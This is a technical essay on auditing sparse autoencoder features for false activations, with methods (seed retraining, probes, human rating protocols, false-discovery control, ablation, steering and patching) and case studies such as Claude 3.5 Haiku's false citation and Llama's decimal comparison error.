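Other tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which dictionaries with fixed random decoders were markedly worse at controlling GPT-2's choice of which of two people a sentence refers to. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a trained dictionary with a random encoder of the same size on term-matching tasks. The trained dictionary scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher on the biomedical tasks, while the random one did worse than the model's raw activity. The comparison is somewhat uneven because 11% of the random features never fired on the sample used to set their threshold.

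A different control randomises the network instead of the dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues found that dictionaries for untrained language models had features about as interpretable as those for trained ones (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, 2025). But the difference between trained and untrained models is large where the right answer is known exactly. In models trained on chess games, features from the best dictionaries reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for an untrained model.

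A good label score is weak evidence that a feature belongs to the model, so an auditor needs to check the disputed activation itself.

### Repeat the extraction

The easiest check is to retrain the dictionary from a different random seed and look for the same feature, usually defined as one whose direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original. If the matching feature doesn't fire on the same input, the original activation may have been an accident of the first training run.

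Features that look important can be the least reproducible. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranks GPT-2 features by how much removing each one harms the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of a random 50. This happens because a few extremely large values in the network's activity put most of the variance along a single direction. Each run rebuilds that direction from a different set of features, whose components in other directions cancel out. Removing one of these features disrupts the cancellation and badly harms the predictions, regardless of how the feature is labeled.

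The remedy is to remove that direction before training the dictionary and add it back afterwards. In affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The problem was much milder in Gemma models to begin with.

Retraining the dictionary with a new seed can't reliably reveal absorption or hedging, because every run has the same objective and may produce the same error. The auditor should therefore also vary the dictionary's size and L0.

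| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A false activation disappears with a new seed | Accident of one training run |
| A false activation disappears in a larger dictionary, or at a higher L0 | Hedging |
| A missed activation disappears in a smaller dictionary | Absorption |
| Nothing changes | An error in the model, or a fault that all the dictionaries share |

These are only indications, because a larger dictionary can also split a single true feature into several. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that, on artificial data with two true features, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features achieved a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two.

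### Compare with a supervised probe

A probe trained on the network's raw activity doesn't use the dictionary, so the dictionary's errors don't affect it. It is also usually the better detector when the property is known in advance. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tests probes under scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifts in the type of input. In all four conditions, probes built on dictionary features did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression on the raw activity.

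For the soup, the auditor would train a probe to separate contracts and statutes from other texts. The other texts must include plenty of numbered instructions, or the probe may learn to detect numbering. If the feature fires on the soup but the probe does not, the dictionary is more likely at fault than the model. If both fire, that is evidence of a model error, but weaker evidence than it seems, because interference can also affect a linear probe. In the example with ten cooking features, a probe along the legal direction would also read 0.5.

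The auditor should also train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. In the chess experiments, probes on an untrained model scored 0.89 at detecting whether castling was still allowed, because this can be guessed from how far the game has gone. A probe that does equally well on both networks shows little about what the trained network has learned.

### Inspect what the dictionary left out

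The remainder, which is the difference between the network's activity and the dictionary's reconstruction, is easy to overlook when the reconstruction appears nearly perfect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance, but almost all of that variance lay along a single dominant direction. Outside that direction, the dictionary left 33% of the variance unexplained. A larger dictionary may not help much, because different dictionaries tend to have their largest errors on the same texts.

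A linear probe makes the remainder easy to examine. If **p** is the probe's direction, **x** the activity and **x̂** the reconstruction, the reading splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{p}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{p}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

In the hedging example, the recipe's activity was (0, 3) and the merged feature reconstructed it as (1.5, 1.5), leaving a remainder of (−1.5, 1.5). A probe for legal text along (1, 0) reads 1.5 from the reconstruction and −1.5 from the remainder. These sum to zero, so the dictionary added legal content that the network didn't have.

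The split is just as useful when a feature stays off. Suppose the "legal text" feature does not activate on a lease, but the probe detects legal content there. If most of the probe's reading comes from the remainder, the dictionary failed to capture that content. If most of it comes from the reconstruction, some other feature represents the content.

### Look for the feature that took over

The auditor can find that other feature by multiplying the strength of each feature active on the lease by the overlap between its direction and the probe's. These products and the decoder's offset add up to the probe's reading of the reconstruction, so the largest products show which features carry the legal content. A "tenancy agreement" feature among them would suggest absorption.

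Overlap alone can be misleading. In the Gemma example, the direction of the "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for words beginning with S. But when the researchers removed the feature, the model's score for the correct letter fell by more than 6 relative to the other letters, while no other feature changed it by as much as 0.5. Removing the feature no longer had this effect after they took the probe's direction out of it, which is good evidence that the feature had absorbed the spelling information.

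Sometimes there is no single replacement. In GPT-2, one two-valued property was spread over at least ten features, each of which fired on a small and mostly separate set of sentences. The auditor may have to collect feature contributions from many leases to find such a group of features. If the auditor finds no group, the remainder holds nothing relevant, and a well-trained probe also fails on the lease, the most likely explanation is that the model did not represent the text as legal.

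## Having people audit features

People may notice things that the labelling model, the judge and the probe all miss, so it is worth showing them a disputed feature. An auditor can ask them three questions:

- What does the feature respond to?
- Is that property present in this input?
- Should the task depend on it?

Only the second question concerns a false activation. The first is about the label, and the third is about relevance. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image feature that responds to flowers. A classifier can reasonably use it to recognise daisies, but flowers are spurious evidence for a monarch butterfly. If photographs of a daisy and a monarch butterfly both contain flowers, the feature's activation is correct in both.

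The labels people give features are often too brief to settle whether an activation is an error. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 features that were labelled by hand for *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The features had only 235 different labels between them, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". If one of those 101 stays off for a plural noun, that may not be an error, because another of them may cover that noun.

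### Salient ImageNet

In the best-known large audits, people have judged the relevance of features. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, studied an image classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, because people can more easily recognise what the neurons in such a model respond to. For each of 232 object classes, they chose the five neurons in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the model's prediction of that class, which gave 1,160 pairs of a class and a feature.

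Online workers saw two panels for each pair of class and feature. The first showed the five images that most activated the feature, out of those the model had assigned to the class. Each image came with a heatmap of the regions that activated the feature and a copy altered to exaggerate what the feature detects. The second panel described the class with names, a definition, Wikipedia links and three photographs. Workers decided whether the highlighted area was part of the main object, a separate object, or the background. They also gave a reason and rated their confidence.

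Five workers judged each pair, and the pair counted as spurious if at least three chose "separate object" or "background". They judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one spurious feature.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the audit to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with five features per class. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs spurious and the other 4,370 "core", meaning part of the object. In 15 classes, they judged all five features spurious.

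A follow-up study tested whether the first five images were typical. Workers compared heatmaps for 15 images from the 260 in the class that most activated the feature. For 96.5% of the core features and 86.8% of the spurious ones, a majority said the heatmaps all showed the same thing. The original five images may therefore have been misleading about what the feature detects for about one spurious feature in eight.

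The follow-up did not recheck whether that thing belonged to the object, so it doesn't validate the "core" and "spurious" verdicts. It also covered only the top fifth of each class by activation, so it did not test weak activations.

### What a heatmap can't show

A heatmap shows where a feature responds, but several things may be in the same place. In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, the heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and only the altered image showed that the feature detected the wires. They also warn that the method may miss signals with no particular location, such as a person's gender.

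In *DiffExplainer*, Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) compared the workers' verdicts with those of an automatic method. They generated images that strongly activated both a feature and its class, then measured how much of each image showed the object itself. They counted the feature as spurious if the object was mostly absent. The two methods mostly agreed on classes where workers had found all five features spurious or none, but agreed only about 50% of the time on classes with a mixture. The sample contained equal numbers of classes with one, two, three and four spurious features, so workers had called exactly half of these features spurious, and random guessing would have agreed with them just as often.

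Pennisi and colleagues blame the heatmaps and altered images for misleading the workers. The automatic method could equally be at fault, since the comparison has no third standard to check both against. Pennisi and colleagues also object that audits of this kind often dismiss useful context as spurious. Singla and colleagues accept a version of this point, noting that a flame can hide the burning match but is still good evidence that there is a match.

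### SHIFT: removing what a person judges irrelevant

*Sparse Feature Circuits* introduced SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects the features behind a classifier's decisions and removes the irrelevant ones. The researchers tested it on a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses. The labels matched both profession and gender, so they didn't determine which one the classifier was supposed to learn.

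The researchers found 67 features of a small language model, Pythia-70M, that affected the classifier's accuracy. For each feature, they looked at the texts that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women. They then set those 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

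| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing the 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After removing 55 features chosen with true gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

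For the fourth row, the researchers used gender labels from the balanced data to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. People choosing features without those labels did equally well on average, and better for the worst group. The comparison is less demanding than it looks, because any two sets of 55 features drawn from the same 67 must share at least 43. Removing 55 of the 67 at random would be a useful control. The people who chose the features had also designed the test, so they knew gender was the signal to remove.

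These results validate the judgements about which features were relevant, but they can't show whether any of the 55 features ever activated in error. Removing a feature for women can help this classifier whether the feature is accurate or wrongly activates for half the men.

Removing hand-picked features has been less effective by itself in larger models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Gemma-2-2B it raised profession accuracy only from 69.6% to 72.8%, although gender accuracy fell nearly to chance. Retraining the classifier afterwards raised profession accuracy to 94.2%. A simple probe on a few dictionary features reached 90.5%, so most of the benefit may not require a person to judge each feature.

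### The automated version

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into a score for dictionaries. A language model takes the person's place. It sees the five texts that activate a feature most and the five tokens the feature promotes most, and rates how closely the feature relates to profession and to gender. A program then removes influential features that the model considers unrelated to profession. The score is

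$$S = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{original}}}$$

where each *A* is a profession accuracy on balanced data and the ideal classifier is one trained directly on the intended property. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that removal did as well as better training data. By this formula, the original hand-picked removal scores (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

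Karvonen and colleagues also computed scores without the language model. These scores correlated at 0.81 with the ones that used it and take only seconds to compute, but they measure how well a dictionary separates two concepts and no longer test judgements of relevance.

They found that scores generally rose as dictionaries trained for longer, and they took this as a sign that the measure worked. Chanin later recommended dropping this score and one other, so it is a poor basis for choosing a dictionary today. That doesn't undermine the original experiment with human judges.

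### Agreement beyond chance

When several people audit the same activations, the percentage on which they agree can be misleading, because some of that agreement may be chance. Suppose two auditors read the same 100 passages that activate a "legal text" feature, and each decides that 90 contain legal language and 10 do not. Even if their decisions were unrelated, they would be expected to agree on about 82 of the passages.

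| | Second auditor: legal | Second auditor: not legal |
|---|---|---|
| First auditor: legal | 83 | 7 |
| First auditor: not legal | 7 | 3 |

They agree on 86 passages. But two people who each answered "legal" 90% of the time at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Cohen's kappa, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a standard correction, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the auditors used:

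$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.22$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In the guide, values above 0.6 are generally acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong. The low value in the example reflects a real problem, because each auditor reported ten false activations and only three were on both lists.

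Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If both auditors had called half the passages legal and still agreed on 86%, kappa would be 0.72. So an auditor should publish the whole table along with kappa.

Published values vary widely depending on the question. In *From Input to Output*, two annotators assessed explanations of 40 features. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) compares two people's grades for explanations written by language models. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), Yeo, Kang and colleagues asked four clinicians to rate 30 feature labels from a model of hospital records. In *Finding Holes*, nine pathologists looked for cribriform glands, a sieve-like growth pattern in prostate cancer.

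| Judgement | Source | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the explanation of the feature plausible? | *From Input to Output* | 0.83 |
| How are the feature's input and output labels related? | *From Input to Output* | 0.58 |
| Is the final answer good or correct? | *Circuit Explainers* | 0.80 and 0.96 |
| Does the proposed experiment test the hypothesis? | *Circuit Explainers* | 0.46 |
| Is the feature related to gender, or to profession? (person and language model) | Karvonen and colleagues | 0.44 and 0.58 |
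| Is the clinical label plausible? | Yeo and colleagues | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| Is the cribriform pattern present? | *Finding Holes* | 0.35 to 0.62 |

These values aren't strictly comparable, since the scales and the mix of answers differ. Karvonen and colleagues' figures may also be too high, because the researchers had adjusted the model's instructions after looking at disagreements on 60 examples.

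The clinicians had low agreement but gave high ratings, averaging 4.07 to 4.40. If nearly every label gets a high rating, there is little variation to agree about. The averages suggest the labels are plausible overall, but the ratings are a weak guide to which individual labels are bad.

Raters can agree on most single answers and still score features differently. *C²R* (2026) reports that people and a language model made the same prediction about whether a feature would fire 97.3% of the time, but their scores for features had a correlation of only 0.74.

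### Audits by medical experts

Experts can also predict activations from a label, which is closer to judging whether a property is present. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read 30 passages, each paired with a feature's label, and judged whether the feature would fire. Their averaged answers were right for 27. In the other three, the feature fired when the experts expected it not to, which would look like a false activation to an auditor. These were 3 of the 15 activating passages, even though the researchers drew the features from the 60 with the best label scores. The experts' predictions alone can't show whether the errors came from the labels or the features.

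*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) uses expert judgements made before the features existed. Panels of three pathologists had outlined growth patterns in prostate tissue. The researchers then adjusted a dictionary of 2,048 features so that some would match the outlines, and named 69 of the features after six patterns. Because the pathologists never saw the features, the activations could not influence their judgements.

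The researchers tested the features on tissue from panels whose outlines they had not used for the adjustment. They measured the chance that a spot showing a pattern activates the matching features more than a spot without it. This was 95% for cords of cancer cells and 90% for cribriform glands, but only 72% for comedonecrosis, an area of dead tissue inside a tumour. Only one of the five features named after comedonecrosis was associated with it more closely than with any other pattern. Most of the five also belonged to the set for cords, because the two patterns tend to occur together. An auditor who trusted the name would count these features' activations on cords as errors, but the name is more likely to be wrong than the activations.

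### When agreement can serve as the standard

Auditors can agree and still be wrong, because agreement shows only that they apply a definition in the same way. As with automatic judges, adding more auditors helps only with mistakes they don't share. If all the auditors have the same false expectation about one item in ten, a majority vote will be wrong on those items no matter how many auditors vote. This happens with patterns that predict well but look wrong to people, since everyone will confidently call them errors.

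Some properties have no better standard than expert judgement. Pathologists defined the cribriform pattern by its appearance, so "cribriform" means roughly what most trained pathologists would call cribriform. Zafeiriou and colleagues cite evidence linking the pattern to worse outcomes for patients, so the category isn't arbitrary. An auditor would need a very good reason to overrule a panel of pathologists about it.

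That argument supports using a panel rather than a single expert. In *Finding Holes*, the pathologist who had annotated the model's training data had an average kappa of 0.61 with the other pathologists, while the model reached 0.66. If the auditor had used any one of the nine pathologists as the standard, many of the model's "errors" would have been ordinary differences of opinion.

A more direct measurement, such as an experimental structure for a protein, should take precedence over agreement among auditors when one exists. If experts' usage defines the property, a majority of a panel is a reasonable standard, and cases that split the panel should stay unresolved.

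### A protocol for the audit

An auditor who wants to know whether "legal text" fires falsely could proceed as follows:

1. **Ask about presence first.** Give the raters the written definition and ask only whether each passage contains contract or statute language. Ask what the feature detects, and whether the task should use it, after they have finished.
2. **Keep the raters blind.** Hide the activations, the heatmaps and the other raters' answers. Choose raters who did not build the dictionary or write the label.
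3. **Include low activations.** Sample passages on which the feature fires strongly, weakly and not at all. Wang and colleagues found the least activating images useful for this reason. For one feature, the waterbird photographs that activated it most had water in the background and those that activated it least had land, which showed that it tracked the scenery.
4. **Use random features as controls.** Mix in passages that activate randomly chosen features which fire about as often, much as the blinded check in the sensitivity study mixed in texts written for other features.
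5. **Allow "cannot tell".** In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), pathologists could mark an image as uncertain, and the analysis either excluded those answers or treated them as a separate category. Reporting both is safer, because excluding the hard cases usually makes agreement look better.
6. **Report agreement separately for each group of passages.** Raters may agree about strong activations and differ about weak ones, and a single kappa would hide this.

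Suppose the auditor samples 40 passages of each kind, and a majority of raters finds legal language in these numbers:

| Passages | Legal language found | Not found | Cannot tell or no majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Legal text" fires strongly | 36 | 2 | 2 |
| "Legal text" fires weakly | 21 | 13 | 6 |
| "Legal text" is off | 1 | 38 | 1 |
| A random feature fires | 1 | 39 | 0 |

The last row suggests that the raters don't just see legal language everywhere. If they had found it in 15 of those 40 passages, the auditor would need to tighten the definition and repeat the audit. The 13 weak activations count as errors only if they exceed the threshold set beforehand. The two strong activations without legal language are the best candidates for an intervention.

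## Testing by intervention whether the activation caused the wrong output

After the audit, two passages remained on which the "legal text" feature fires strongly although the raters found no legal language. To learn whether those activations caused a wrong output, the auditor has to change them and see whether the output changes. In other investigations, the auditor starts with a set of wrong outputs and thousands of features that might have caused them, and so first has to pick out the most likely features to test.

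### Finding suspects

Features that tend to be active when the model is wrong are the obvious candidates to test. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a tool that ranks features by the model's error rate on the inputs that activate them, or by the rate of one particular mistake, such as classifying a science article as business. Five doctoral students tried the tool on a classifier of news articles with a dictionary of 6,144 features. Some found features with high error rates but couldn't tell from the short excerpts whether the model had misclassified the articles or the dataset had mislabelled them. The dataset's labels therefore need checking before features are ranked by error rate.

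Even with perfect labels, a search through thousands of features will flag some harmless ones. Suppose a dictionary has 20,000 features with no connection to the model's errors, and an auditor tests each at the 1% level, so each has a 1% chance of passing by accident. About 200 will pass. If the dictionary also contains 100 features that are connected to the errors, and the test detects 80 of them, the auditor will have flagged 280 features, of which about 71% are harmless.

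One remedy is to divide the 1% cut-off by the number of tests, which makes even one false suspect unlikely but may also exclude most of the real ones. A common compromise is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false suspects on the list. With a cut-off of 0.04%, for example, about 8 of the 20,000 harmless features would pass, so a list of 80 suspects would be about 10% false.

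A stricter cut-off doesn't remove features that merely accompany the one responsible. If a model invents answers about obscure athletes, its features for sport and for surnames will both be more active on the wrong answers, and those correlations are real. The knockoff method tests whether a feature helps to predict the outcome when the other features are already taken into account. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied it to a dictionary in four steps:

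1. For each feature, generate a decoy (the "knockoff") that has the same correlations with the other features, without using the outcomes.
2. Train one classifier to predict the outcome from the features and decoys together.
3. Give feature *j* a score equal to the size of its weight minus the size of its decoy's weight:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

4. Select every feature that scores at least *t*, where *t* is the smallest threshold that satisfies

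$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

Here # means "the number of" and *q* is the false discovery rate the auditor will accept. A feature that adds nothing is as likely to score below its decoy as above it, so the number of scores at or below −*t* estimates how many harmless features score at least *t*. If 50 features score 0.2 or more and four score −0.2 or less, the estimated share of false suspects is (1 + 4)/50, or 10%.

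Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features in a dictionary for Pythia-70M, using sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. With *q* at 10%, the method selected 129 features. The guarantee is only approximate here, because Enkhbayar generated the decoys as if activations were normally distributed, but dictionary activations are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 383 features carry no relevant signal is too strong, because a relevant feature can miss the threshold when the sample is small. To look for causes of error, an auditor would replace the sentiment labels with labels for whether the model's answer was wrong, then confirm the selected features on fresh inputs.

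The choice among correlated candidate causes can still be arbitrary. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examines neurons whose activity predicts that a model will give a false answer. Suppressing them changed accuracy more than suppressing random neurons did. But the selection method had picked representatives from larger groups of correlated neurons, and no neuron appeared in its selections for all three question-answering datasets.

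Attribution methods quickly estimate how much each feature contributes to a classifier's score, without intervening on the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared such estimates with the measured effects of 116 features on whether GPT-2 was more likely to output "wonderful" or "awful" after a film review. Three attribution methods agreed fairly well with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80). However, their correlations with the size of the measured effects were at most 0.28, and their averaged scores did not reliably predict which of the two words a feature promoted. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that a feature affects the output.

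### Removing, adding and copying

An audit of a wrong output usually needs evidence about a single run of the model. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly complied with a harmful request. A researcher can look for a change in the model's activity that would have produced a refusal. Finding such a change supports a claim about that run, but not about other prompts.

Three interventions can provide such evidence: ablation, steering and patching, which copies activity from one run of the model into another.

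| Intervention | Question | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation: remove the feature's contribution | Does the output depend on this activation? | The dictionary's plain reconstruction, and removal of other active features |
| Steering: add the feature's direction | Can this direction produce the output? | Random directions of equal size, at several strengths |
| Patching: copy activity from an input the model gets right | Does the difference between the two inputs act through this place? | Inputs that differ only in the property under test |

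Replacing the model's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction can change the output before anyone edits a feature, so Xie and Al-Moubayed measured every effect against the unedited reconstruction. Suppose a model calls the onion soup recipe "a contract". The table shows how far the model's score for "contract" exceeds its score for "recipe" under different conditions.

| Condition | "Contract" minus "recipe" |
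|---|---|
| Original activity | +1.2 |
| Plain reconstruction | +0.7 |
| Reconstruction without "legal text" | −0.4 |
| Reconstruction without one of 20 other active features | +0.5 to +0.9 |

Comparing the first and third rows suggests that "legal text" accounts for 1.6 points and that removing it corrects the answer. Compared with the plain reconstruction, the effect is only 1.1 points. If removing the feature from the original activity also had a 1.1-point effect, it would leave +0.1, and the model would still answer "a contract". The auditor should check this directly by subtracting the feature's contribution from the original activity and leaving everything else in place, including the part the dictionary cannot rebuild.

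The last row uses other *active* features because ablating an inactive one does nothing, which would make any active feature look important by comparison. For steering, the equivalent control is a set of random directions of the same length. If a feature's direction were no more effective than a random one, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of having a larger effect than every one of 19 random directions.

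Steering in a random direction can also damage the output. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports that strong random steering of the language model Qwen3-1.7B cut the variety of words in its output by about a third. The usual checks for broken text, which look for very short outputs and repeated words, could miss the problem even when variety had fallen to a third of normal. An auditor who sees a wrong answer disappear should therefore read the new output, because the model may have stopped producing sensible answers altogether.

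Patching requires carefully matched inputs. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". The paired sentences differed only in the names. If Δ is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other one, the effect of a patch is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

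The "clean" sentence supplies the activity and the "corrupt" sentence receives it. One attention head, a component that moves information between words, had a recovery of 1.02 by itself, another had 0.32, and a third had −0.54. A head can close the whole gap even though others also contribute, so these figures are not shares of responsibility, and full recovery does not identify a sole cause.

### A false citation

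*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how features lead to an output in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, the model gave a wrong answer without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it chose "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that Karpathy did not co-write.

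To find the features involved, the researchers approximated the model's neurons with 30 million features and drew a graph of how these affected one another on a given prompt. The graph describes the approximation, so they used it to form hypotheses, which they tested on the original model. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those prompts.

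The first, easier question was which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is unfamiliar to the model, which output an apology and a statement that it could find no record of such an athlete. The graph showed a group of "can't answer" features that appear to be on by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this group further. Other features promoted the names of sports, but the "can't answer" features outweighed them.

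For the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known answer" and "known entity" features were active and suppressed the "can't answer" group, so the model answered "Basketball". The researchers then changed the "known answer" and "known entity" features on four prompts.

| Person in the question | Original answer | Change to the "known" features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Apology | Strengthened | An apparently random sport, in one case chess |
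| Michael Jordan | "Basketball" | Inhibited | Sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Josh Batson, a co-author of the study | Apology | Strengthened | An invented answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | The wrong paper | Strongly inhibited | Eventually, a refusal |

On the Batson prompt, none of the "known answer" features were active before the intervention. On the Karpathy prompt, several of them were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Karpathy's name activated these features even though the model didn't know the answer. Once the researchers suppressed the refusal, the model produced a plausible guess.

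Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt, however, was not enough to make the model refuse. The interventions also generally had to be much stronger than the features' original activations to have interesting effects. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The intervention strengths affect what the Karpathy result can show. In this study, inhibiting a feature means setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, which does more than switch it off. As an invented example, suppose the model refuses when its "can't answer" activation exceeds 4. That activation is 5 by default, the "known answer" feature subtracts twice its own activation, and an undiscovered mechanism subtracts another 1.5.

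| "Known answer" activation | "Can't answer" activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as found | 2.5 | Names a paper |
| 0, switched off | 3.5 | Names a paper |
| −0.5, inhibited | 4.5 | Refuses |

In this example, changing the feature can change the output, but its original activation did not determine whether the model named a paper, because the model would have named one without it. Finding a refusal only at negative settings would be evidence of another, undiscovered mechanism. An auditor should therefore report the output when the activation is set to exactly zero, as well as the strength at which the output changes.

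### Was the "known answer" feature wrong?

Even if the feature caused the false citation, its activation may have been correct. It could mean that the name is familiar, which is true of Karpathy, or that the model knows the answer, which is false. Jordan and Batkin can't help distinguish these readings, because both are true for Jordan and neither is true for Batkin. That requires a familiar name in a question the model cannot answer, or an unfamiliar name in one that it can.

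| | The model knows the answer | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | Jordan's sport | A paper by Karpathy |
| Unfamiliar name | Batkin's sport, when the prompt states it | Batkin's sport, when it does not |

If the feature fires throughout the top row and stays off in the bottom row, it represents familiarity. In that case its activation for Karpathy was correct, and the error arose in later steps, where a familiar name leads the model to answer. If the feature follows the columns instead, its activation for Karpathy was a misrepresentation. None of the published prompts fills the bottom-left cell, and the weak activation for Karpathy fits both readings because Jordan is much more famous.

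Earlier work on smaller models has the same ambiguity. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for features in Google's Gemma 2 models that separate known from unknown athletes, films, cities and songs. It counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. These labels apply to the entity as a whole, so they can't distinguish recognizing a name from being able to answer a particular question about it.

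Their interventions do show that the features affect refusals. On 100 questions about unknown entities of each type, steering with the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every time. Steering with the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The researchers compared both features with ten random ones at the same layer and strength.

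The added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own activation vector at that layer. If an added vector is at right angles to the original activation, the sum has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the added direction and only 0.45 with the original. Later layers receive input quite unlike that of an ordinary run, so the result is weak evidence of what the feature does at its usual strength.

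Ferrando and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by altering the model's weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction. Refusals fell sharply. Since nothing was added, this is better evidence that the model ordinarily uses the direction when it refuses. But the experiment doesn't confirm the "unknown" label, because the model might also use the direction for other, overlapping content.

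### Bible verses and decimal numbers

In another well-known case, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, wrongly answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. In 2024 the research lab Transluce reported that neurons associated with Bible verses were active on this question, and that suppressing them led the model to answer correctly. A plausible explanation is that verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8.

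*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) instead traces the same model's mistake to the format of the prompt, since the model answers correctly in a simpler format. Intervening on any eight of the sixteen even-numbered attention heads in the tenth layer was enough to correct the error, and this worked in all 3,000 trials. The correct and incorrect runs had between 40% and 60% of dictionary features in common. The paper interprets this as a sign that the two runs use shared components in different ways.

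The two accounts are rival explanations, but both repairs could correct the output. The attention heads might pass on information that later activates the verse neurons, or the two interventions might act on separate routes to the same answer. To find out, a researcher could repair the heads and check whether the verse neurons become less active, then suppress the neurons and check whether the heads' output still affects the answer.

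Neither repair shows that the verse neurons fired in error. They did if they represent "this is a Bible verse", but they may instead represent "these numbers might be ordered like chapter and verse". In that case they fired correctly, and the model's mistake was using that ordering to compare decimals. Software versions follow the same order, so under the second interpretation the neurons should also respond to "version 9.11". Measuring their responses to a new set of version numbers might therefore show which interpretation is right, which an intervention can't do.

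### Accurate features with little effect

Jedryszek and colleagues tested whether the directions of their Boltz-1 probes could change the predicted structures. They added the directions for helices, strands and coils (the rest of the chain) to the model's activations for 97 proteins not used for training, at a strength of 16 times the typical variation along each direction. They then compared the results with those from adding random directions.

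Adding the helix direction raised the share of helix residues in the predicted structures by 3.9 percentage points, and adding the coil direction raised the share of coil residues by 6.1 points. The strand direction identified strands with an F1 of 0.78 and a precision of 0.93, but adding it lowered the share of strand residues by 0.1 points and turned some helices into coil. It raised the share of strand residues by no more than 0.3 points at any of the 13 layers tested.

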